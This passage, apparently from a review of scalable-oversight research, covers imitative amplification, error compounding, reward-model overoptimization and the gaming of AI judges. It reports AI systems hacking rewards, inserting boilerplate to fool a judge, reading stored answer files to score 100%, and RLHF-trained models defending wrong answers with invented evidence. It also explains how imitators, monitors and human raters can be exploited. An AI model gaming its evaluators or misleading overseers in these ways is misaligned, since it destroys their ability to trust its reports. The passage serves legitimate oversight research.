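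The theory also assumes that the learner can start again. DAgger runs half-trained models to find out where they go wrong. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm and the learner can restart. Developers can also allow restarts during training by letting the model review a copy of a program, or by saving a network before each round and restoring it if the round goes badly. After release, some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a password. Some guarantees don't require restarts, but they depend on the model asking the human at the right moments.

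DAgger requires a human who can still give good answers in the situations the model reaches. A driver can usually see how to get back on the road, but a reviewer who first sees a program after 99 changes she never checked may not understand it well enough to say what should happen next. Her answers may therefore be least reliable where correction matters most.

Finally, the theorems apply to a single model in an environment that follows fixed rules. They don't cover imitators that answer one another's questions, or a coding agent that learns from the verdicts it receives and can find out which bad changes the model approves.

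## What happens when imitations are combined and then imitated again?

In imitative amplification, imitators answer one another's questions and the next imitator learns from the result, so every model after the first imitates a system built from earlier imitators.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person asks copies of the current model which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then weighs the replies and picks a design. The choice requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept. The next model is trained on the person's final answers to many such questions, so it has to learn those judgments too.

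The first model answers at random, so the person can only handle questions that need no help. The model learns those answers and can then help the person with slightly harder questions. Anyone can read the person's sub-questions and the helpers' replies, but the newly trained model may reach the same answer in a completely different way.

### Copies of copies

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky used the letter D for the amount of imperfection that an amplification scheme can tolerate. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with at most that much imperfection. A DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified system that consists of D-imitations. He said he would start to take a practical interest in the approach if he believed all of the following:

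- Developers can build AIs capable of learning both kinds of imitation before some other AI ends the world.
- Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy.
- A group of D-imitations is capable enough for a "pivotal act", his term for an action large enough to end the danger from other AI projects, and the good intentions of the members govern what the group does. A DD-imitation of the group keeps both properties.
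- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the copying faithfully or extract faithful copies from many AIs that they don't trust.

Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust one AI that far wouldn't use the same method to build a safe AI directly. If they had to rely on untrusted AIs, he wanted a scheme that needed about 100 trustworthy people rather than millions, and ran perhaps 20 times slower than an ordinary AI rather than a million times slower. Christiano was stricter about speed and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

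The condition about goodness is harder to meet for DD-imitations because we measure their imperfection against the amplified system rather than the person. If that system already differs from what the person would want, even a perfect copy of it will differ by the same amount.

### Errors in a tree

Suppose that a person splits a question into three, each helper splits its own question into three, and so on for five levels below the original question. The number of nodes, each with one person or copy at work, is

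$$1+3+9+27+81+243 = 364$$

If each node has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{364} \approx 0.69$$

There is a 31% chance of at least one error. Many errors would do no harm, because the node above might detect a strange reply or not need it. But a malicious reply could be written to avoid detection.

The standard remedy is to have three copies answer each question and take the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of an error anywhere in the tree falls to about 0.1%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one error in ten is shared by all three copies, most of the benefit disappears:

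| Copies per node | Shared errors | Chance of at least one wrong node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 31% |
| 3 | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | One in ten | 3.7% |
| 3 | All | 31% |

Voting raises the error rate on questions that the copies usually get wrong. If three copies each have an independent 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano called the problem of building a more reliable system out of less reliable agents "reliability amplification". He considered an agent that is good with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and malicious with probability $\varepsilon$. Three such agents discuss a decision, then each proposes an action and votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

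The chance that two or more agents are malicious is about $3\varepsilon^2$, so the main risk is that exactly one of the three is, which has a probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the malicious agent's proposal wins a third of the time and the overall risk is still about $\varepsilon$, but any ability to recognise good proposals reduces that risk.

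This is harder than ordinary majority voting because many questions have more than one good answer. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. If agents with different good answers can't agree, no vote can bring the risk of a bad answer below 1%. With long plans, the agent whose first step wins may also be the only one that knows how to continue. The agents also have to be about equally capable, because a malicious superintelligence could outargue two well-meaning humans.

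Each round of amplification raises the error rate, and reliability amplification must lower it again. Suppose an answer depends on ten helpers, and an error by any one of them makes it wrong. Without voting, an initial error rate of 0.1% becomes 1% after one round, 10% after two and 63% after three, even if each new model copies the assisted person perfectly. If three independent groups of helpers answer each question and the majority decides, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ becomes about $3(10\varepsilon)^2$, which is lower than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.3%.

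Distillation then adds errors of its own, because the new model doesn't copy perfectly. If it adds $\delta$ each round, the error rate in the next round is roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\text{next}} \approx 3(10\varepsilon)^2 + \delta$$

Starting from 0.1%, small differences in $\delta$ have large effects:

| Round | Distillation adds 0.05% | Distillation adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.13% |
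| 5 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.33% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 13% |

With the smaller $\delta$, the error rate levels off and the process could continue indefinitely. With the larger $\delta$, it rises slowly for ten rounds and then sharply. A developer who stopped checking after round five would have seen an error rate below 0.2% and had little reason to worry. Christiano argued more generally that the scheme should work if voting reduces errors more than proportionally and errors are rare enough to begin with. He added that the reliability of the human and of the learning method both limit how low the error rate can go.

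### Attacks that work on every copy

Voting among copies does not help against an input that makes every copy fail. Christiano's example was an argument that persuades him to sabotage a group project. If ten copies of him read it, all ten will sabotage the project. He called the problem of making a group harder to attack than its members "security amplification".

He proposed solving this by splitting each input so finely that no copy sees the whole attack. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A different copy could read each word and answer questions about it, while other copies use the answers to work out what the sentence means. An attacker would then have to get one of the copies to produce the phrase itself.

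To make this more precise, Christiano defined the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person picking questions at random, in a wide variety of ways, would come up with $Q$. An attack is complex if it would take many random questions to hit upon it. The scheme works if the copies can keep splitting questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one person. By Christiano's estimate, if a copy splits a question into 16 parts, each part must leave out about five bits of information about the original. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming it for $10^{30}$.

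Splitting a task loses the skills that depend on seeing the whole. A translator who never sees a full sentence translates badly, and after enough splitting the system may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, hoping that the system could make up for it by learning from outside sources. The researcher Wei Dai argued that a person's understanding of how to be helpful and leave the user in control might be lost in the same way. Christiano awarded $5,000 for this criticism in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for objections to his approach.

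He awarded $3,000 for another objection, from a commenter called eric_langlois, who pointed out that such a system can in effect run any computer program. An attacker could therefore supply a harmful program in pieces, and the copies could run it without any of them reading anything suspicious. Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that splitting could not solve the problem by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

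Security amplification can at best remove weaknesses that come from the human. Distillation may again introduce weaknesses that no human has, such as vulnerability to the magic phrase, and every copy of the newly trained model will share them.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

Even with no errors or attacks, a tree of well-meaning people might not do what its members want. Yudkowsky called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The whole room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, so his taste in food wouldn't affect what the room orders from a Chinese restaurant. Similarly, if each person in the tree works for one day on a fragment and nobody sees the overall plan, their good intentions may not affect it.

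Yudkowsky asked how people who know only arithmetic, and who can learn algebra in their one day of work, could together invent an advanced, calculus-based method of training neural networks. He suspected they could do so only by following the steps of a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

Christiano replied that his case rested on combining agents without adding harmful optimisation, not on assuming that a system is good because its parts are. He conceded that good agents could add such optimisation by accident. For example, one copy might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values. It might then ask which action scores best by that description. Both questions look harmless, but together they create an agent that maximises a possibly flawed description of the user's values. The people in the tree would need to recognise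 this danger, and Christiano thought that would probably require theoretical progress. He saw the dispute with Yudkowsky as mainly about whether people can split hard thinking into small parts, and wanted to settle it with experiments.

Hubinger is more optimistic about the tree itself. Since it contains only humans, he argues, developers can control what those humans do and so ensure that all the optimisation comes from them. Otherwise, the optimisation might come from ideas that spread through the tree because they prompt people to pass them on. In a discussion of the idea, he said there was a strong case that the tree would be safe if its members followed an instruction not to run arbitrary programs. One commenter replied that human society is also made up only of humans, but often does things that no intelligent person would choose.

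Another critic doubted that a tree under such restrictions could solve hard problems. To find better ways of splitting questions than people already use, for instance, it might have to generate many candidates and keep the ones its members approve of most. This would bring back the danger that imitation was supposed to avoid, since a powerful search for approval can find proposals that fool people. Hubinger answered that this suggested the tree would be too weak, not unsafe. His critics replied that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since one could tell everyone in the tree to answer only arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his claim as a prediction that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak than dangerous. The disagreement is about whether any instructions would permit enough search to be useful but not enough to be dangerous, and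 nobody has produced instructions that do.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objects in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* to the idea that a round of amplification can "preserve" alignment. A spam filter is safe as long as it can't control who sends or receives messages. Developers want to give the next model harder tasks and more power, so showing that it filters spam just as safely isn't enough. A helper also can't judge a small task without its context. For example, whether it is acceptable to run over a pigeon on the way to an important meeting depends on whether the pigeon is the last male of its species.

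Armstrong also describes how training by imitation alone could turn into a search for approval. Suppose a person asks several helpers for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan the person likes. The new model learns to produce plans of that kind, and after a few rounds the helpers may be experts at getting approval. In the simplest version, the person picks the best-looking of ten plans each round and the new model copies the choice perfectly. After four rounds, a typical plan looks as good as the best of 10,000 original ones, and a manipulative plan that the first model would offer once in a million attempts could turn up once in a hundred.

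He concludes that repeated amplification and distillation are "a random walk in the space of minds", in which each step satisfies some local test but nothing determines where the process ends. In the comments, a defender of Christiano's approach replied that the copies were meant only to be helpful and leave the user in control, not to learn human values, and that this more limited aim might survive larger errors. The same commenter admitted that this hope could be false. Armstrong was more sympathetic to a limited version, in which people stop after perhaps ten rounds and use the results to help with AI safety research.

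### Experiments on splitting and copying

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed that repeated amplification and distillation can work on puzzles. In one puzzle, a rule rearranges 64 items and the model must determine where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find the item's position after 40 applications, the program that stood in for the human queries the model for its position after 20, then for where another 20 would take it. The models learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

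Errors entered during both imitation and combination. Each model was always less accurate than the assisted system it was copying. The assisted system was slightly less accurate on questions at one level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies to give one correct answer. These losses did not stop the models from learning, but the puzzles had definite answers and the program could sometimes check replies. For instance, when looking for the shortest path through a network, it rejected any suggested next step that wasn't connected to the current point. The researchers said that their results did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

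Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this with people and no machine learning. It wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They beat chance when the arguments were split into one or two levels of supporting steps, and with two levels they were more likely to spot at least one bad step in the argument for a false claim. But participants' judgments varied so much that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined them. It is therefore unclear whose judgments a model trained to imitate such people should copy.

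Language models have since completed far longer tasks by splitting them up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose each move, and the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is wrong 0.1% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of even one wrong move is about

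$$1{,}048{,}575 \times \left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\right)^3 \approx 0.001$$

The system made no mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need few extra votes. This is strong evidence that voting can control random errors in a large system of model calls.

However, Meyerson and colleagues also found signs of shared errors. When they included rambling or badly formatted responses, the first two attempts at a move were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. Discarding those responses helped, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The task also suited the method unusually well, because every call to the model included the correct strategy and every move had one right answer. An overseer's judgments often have neither a known strategy nor a single right answer.

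Researchers have also begun to distill split-up work. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that handle a very long prompt by writing code to examine it and sending parts of it to further model calls. The researchers recorded 2,250 attempts by a 480-billion-parameter model and removed those that scored zero or finished in a single turn. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the individual steps of the remaining 1,072. They copied only the skill of splitting and coordinating, much as Christiano and colleagues' human predictor did, and left the small questions to general ability. They filtered out the failures using scores from a benchmark with known answers, which developers would not have when copying an overseer on questions that nobody can mark.

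Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. When every new model started from the same original network and simply copied its predecessor's outputs, the trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models wrote free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes, and in one case increasing the initial training examples from 24 to 26 made the trait fade instead.

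With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The researchers started each model from its predecessor's network and trained it to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original network.

These results support Christiano's view that copying alone does not push a system in a bad direction, whereas repeated selection can. They are less reassuring about DD-imitations. Roe and colleagues treat the fading of a trait as desirable because most of the traits they studied were undesirable, but an overseer's caution could fade in the same way. They also measured the average strength of a trait, which can stay level while rare, serious errors become more common. In addition, each of their models copied a single predecessor rather than a group.

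### Errors that every copy inherits

All of these methods can fail if the human is consistently wrong about something. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, analyses this problem for debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). In debate, one AI, Alice, argues for a claim and another, Bob, argues against it. A human settles their disagreements by answering small questions. Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

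He proposes letting Bob choose a set of questions, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, and replace the human's answers to them with anything Bob likes. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive any set of errors up to that size. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Bob can defeat an argument that depends on a single human answer by including that question in his 1%, so Alice needs several independent lines of support.

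It is hard to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. A person may be right on 99% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters can ask very strange ones. Irving points out that almost all of their questions could fall within the 1% that the person gets wrong. A commenter raised a related worry that if Bob chooses his set after seeing the main claim, he can include every question relevant to it, since those are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Even a true claim might then have no argument that survives.

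Replacing the human with a model adds another source of error. Suppose that the human is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and the model disagrees with her on another 1%. The model is then wrong on at most 2% of ordinary questions. But if a tree asks some kinds of question up to 50 times as often as people normally do, the bound on its error rate is

$$50 \times (1\% + 1\%) = 100\%$$

Extra copies can't correct these errors, because every copy learned them from the same person or the same training run. Agreement among copies may make the answer look better supported than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that debate and similar methods may fail for hard research tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Five reports that each favour a claim by 4 to 1 together favour it by 1,024 to 1 if they are independent, but only by 4 to 1 if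 they all repeat the same mistake or the same insight.

Developers can at least record which questions a trained system asks. Irving suggests estimating the human error rate by giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time and comparing their answers with the original ones. Developers could use the same questions to measure how often a model imitating the overseer differs from the human. But each round of amplification produces a new model that may ask different questions, so an error rate measured in one round may not hold in the next.

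## What happens when another system is trained to satisfy the model?

Suppose that a reward model scores answers exactly as a human overseer would, except for one answer in 1,000, to which it wrongly gives the highest score of all. A system that writes a single answer has a 0.1% chance of producing one of these. If it writes $n$ answers and submits the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-$n$ sampling, the chance is

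$$1-0.999^n$$

| Answers to choose from | Chance of submitting a wrongly scored answer | Divergence from the original system (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 8.2 |

The last column is the KL divergence of the submitted answers from the original ones, calculated with the standard formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Every row uses the same reward model, and only the optimization pressure changes. Halving the number of wrongly scored answers doesn't help for long, because a search through 2,000 answers brings the chance of finding one back to 63%.

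A reward model can therefore have a low average error and cause high regret, which is how much worse the outcome is than the best one available. Suppose that answers have true values from 0 to 1, and that the wrongly scored ones are worth 0 but receive a score of 2. On the original system's answers, the average error is only 0.002. But a system trained without limit to maximise the score will give only worthless answers, so its regret is 1, the highest possible. Conversely, a reward model that adds 2 to every score has an average error of 2 but causes no regret, because the best answer still scores highest.

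### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

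Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling and the second for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the average gain in gold score over the starting system, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised system from the starting one. The researchers estimated α and β from the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later.

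In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Because $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain peaks at a quarter of the divergence at which it reaches zero. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

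Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the language model for diverging from its starting point worked no better than stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

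The same formula suggests why it helps to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their Atari agents. If developers split training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by $\beta d \ln k$, assuming α and β stay the same. Going from one stage to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their language models to be able to deliberately manipulate a proxy. They warned that the formulas may fail for models that can.

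### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the true rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

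$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is a suitable reply to the request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the other term, more divergence can't raise the limit, but it gives the system more room to exploit the proxy's errors. If $p$ is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 8.7 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7.

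In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human, and the proxies had up to 4 billion parameters. As the data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but every faster-growing formula tested fitted much worse. Returns diminish so severely that, according to the formula, doubling the highest gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take several trillion comparisons, even if every answer were suitable for every request.

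The formula limits the average gain but not the harm a system can do by optimizing the score too far. That harm depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

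Suppose that a system wants to raise its average score by 10 using only answers with an error above $t$. It has to choose them with a probability of about $10/t$. The divergence this costs depends on how rare they were to begin with:

| Error above | System chooses such answers | Cost if their original chance was 1/t² (heavy tail) | Cost if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of the time | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
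| 1,000,000 | 0.001% of the time | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

With a heavy tail, the system can get its extra 10 points with almost no divergence by choosing ever rarer and more extreme errors. The rest of the time it behaves as it did before training, so its answers are no better on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score, any target and any limit on divergence. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence can raise true value by any amount.

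Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a system to diverge from its original behavior by about 13 nats and hardly raised its average score. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to true value, and warn that future reward models may have heavier tails. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a cap would not have helped in the example of one answer in 1,000, because the worthless answers would still have received the top score.

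### Does a more accurate reward model train a better system?

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the human. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a system extremely slowly. Reinforcement learning favours an answer according to how far its score is above the average. If all the likely answers have almost the same score, each training step changes the system very little, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

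An experiment tested this using a strong reward model as the truth. It trained a language model on scores from a version that ranked all answers identically but gave them closer scores. The language model improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of its own answers correctly. Early in training, an inaccurate reward model even worked better than the truth. But with longer training, the gains from inaccurate models stopped sooner and could reverse. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

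Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some reward model errors speed up learning. A system that often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones may settle on the mediocre ones, because they get a fairly good score. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answers a low score can prevent this. Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong score that is still below the system's average. When the researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Adjusting the accuracy measure to excuse errors that are harmless according to their theory usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

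*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes that reward models of similar accuracy can produce systems of markedly different quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this mismatch the "proxy gap".

Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for answers a system almost never writes have a negligible effect on training. This is compatible with the example of one answer in 1,000, because their guarantee requires the wrongly scored answers to start out rarer than a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error rare enough to be harmless in a short training run may therefore not be harmless in a longer one. If the other quantities in their formula equal 1, each extra unit of time divides the limit by about 22,000.

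These experiments mostly measure how quickly average quality improves, so they don't show that accuracy is unimportant for safety. A reward model that is excellent by that standard may still give its highest score to a rare, dangerous answer. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit.

### Why an imitator is a weak restraint

In the valve example, limiting the agent's KL divergence from an imitator restrained the agent only weakly because the imitator made a small mistake. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that an open-minded imitator will always make such mistakes in new situations, even if the human it imitates is perfectly safe.

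Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the human so far.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. After the event, it predicts that the human will do whatever earns a high reward.
3. The second program is longer than the first by at most Δ bits, the length needed to describe the event and the reward-seeking behaviour.
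4. Because the event has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions. The data can't favour one over the other, so the second program still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
5. The same is true for every program the imitator considers. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and an agent that switches to this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats.

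The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward function and $E$ the new event. The program also needs the number $v\xi$ to recognise a good enough plan, where $v$ is the reward it aims to exceed and $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant $d$ covers a small amount of general code.

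The agent incurs this divergence only once. If Δ is 100 bits, the agent can pursue reward indefinitely with a total divergence of at most 69 nats. Over a million words, that averages 0.00007 nats per word, which developers who limit the average would hardly notice. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total instead.

More training data barely helps. It uses up some of the simple new events, so the simplest one left takes slightly longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

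No real imitator considers every possible program, and the theorem proves only that some reward-seeking policy diverges little from the imitator, not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A small classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent could diverge from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

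The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at about half the maximum score. The agents used most of their budget early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Comparing pairs of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7%.

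A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. This supports the claim that agents can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the whole theorem, in which the behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward.

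Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead. With high probability, that imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the human would, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

### Optimising against an AI judge

A system can exploit an overseer model without being trained to satisfy it. In many companies, one language model now rewrites another's instructions and keeps whichever version an AI judge scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems to review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code quality.

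In one case, the judge checked whether an AI agent's explanations matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in the documents.

Other failures came from the surrounding software. One optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing usable scores. The software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything instead, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores, so the system selected the broken version as the best. In another case, a data error labelled a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimiser then deleted the agent's correct rules about tax. These scores would have been isolated errors in a single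 evaluation, but in a loop the system changed its own behaviour to fit them.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge itself over six rounds. The judge rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and he counted how often its score exactly matched a reference score:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
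| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower maximum score for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower maximum score for a similar fault in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions did not improve the judge. It improved only when it had to write its reasons before its score, because a judge that gives the score first tends to justify that score. Wahi concludes that developers should restrict what a judge can do instead of asking it to behave differently.

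The evidence for this is weak. The final judge matched the reference scores on only three more repositories than the original judge did. Humans scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and another model, tuned to agree with those human scores, scored the rest, so the table mostly shows how well one AI imitates another. Agreement was 80% on the 15 repositories used for tuning, compared with 51.9% on the full set. The recalibration also didn't involve the systems that had exploited their judges, so it doesn't show whether the improved judge would be harder to exploit.

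Wahi's own solution is to let simple mechanical checks overrule the judge. He also adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. He got the idea by accident, when some agents found stored copies of the answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one whose expected answer made no sense. Without access to the files, the same agent scored 68.1%.

### Errors that belong to the human

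A perfect imitation of the overseer would not prevent all of these failures, because people also give high ratings to bad answers. The total error of a reward model has two parts:

$$\text{score} - \text{true value} = (\text{score} - \text{human rating}) + (\text{human rating} - \text{true value})$$

Only the first part is a failure of imitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the second part was zero by design, because they treated the gold model's score as the truth. They acknowledged that this left out raters who choose what only appears right. In an early example of this error, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

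Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the second part with real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The researchers already knew which were correct. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students judging programs had ten minutes per program.

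Training raised people's approval of the models' work by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the work was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to use.

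For the programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Because people usually wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while different people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. By that measure, it imitated a human judge almost as well as another human would. Much of what the model learned to exploit was therefore a real weakness of the judges, and a more faithful imitation would have shared it.

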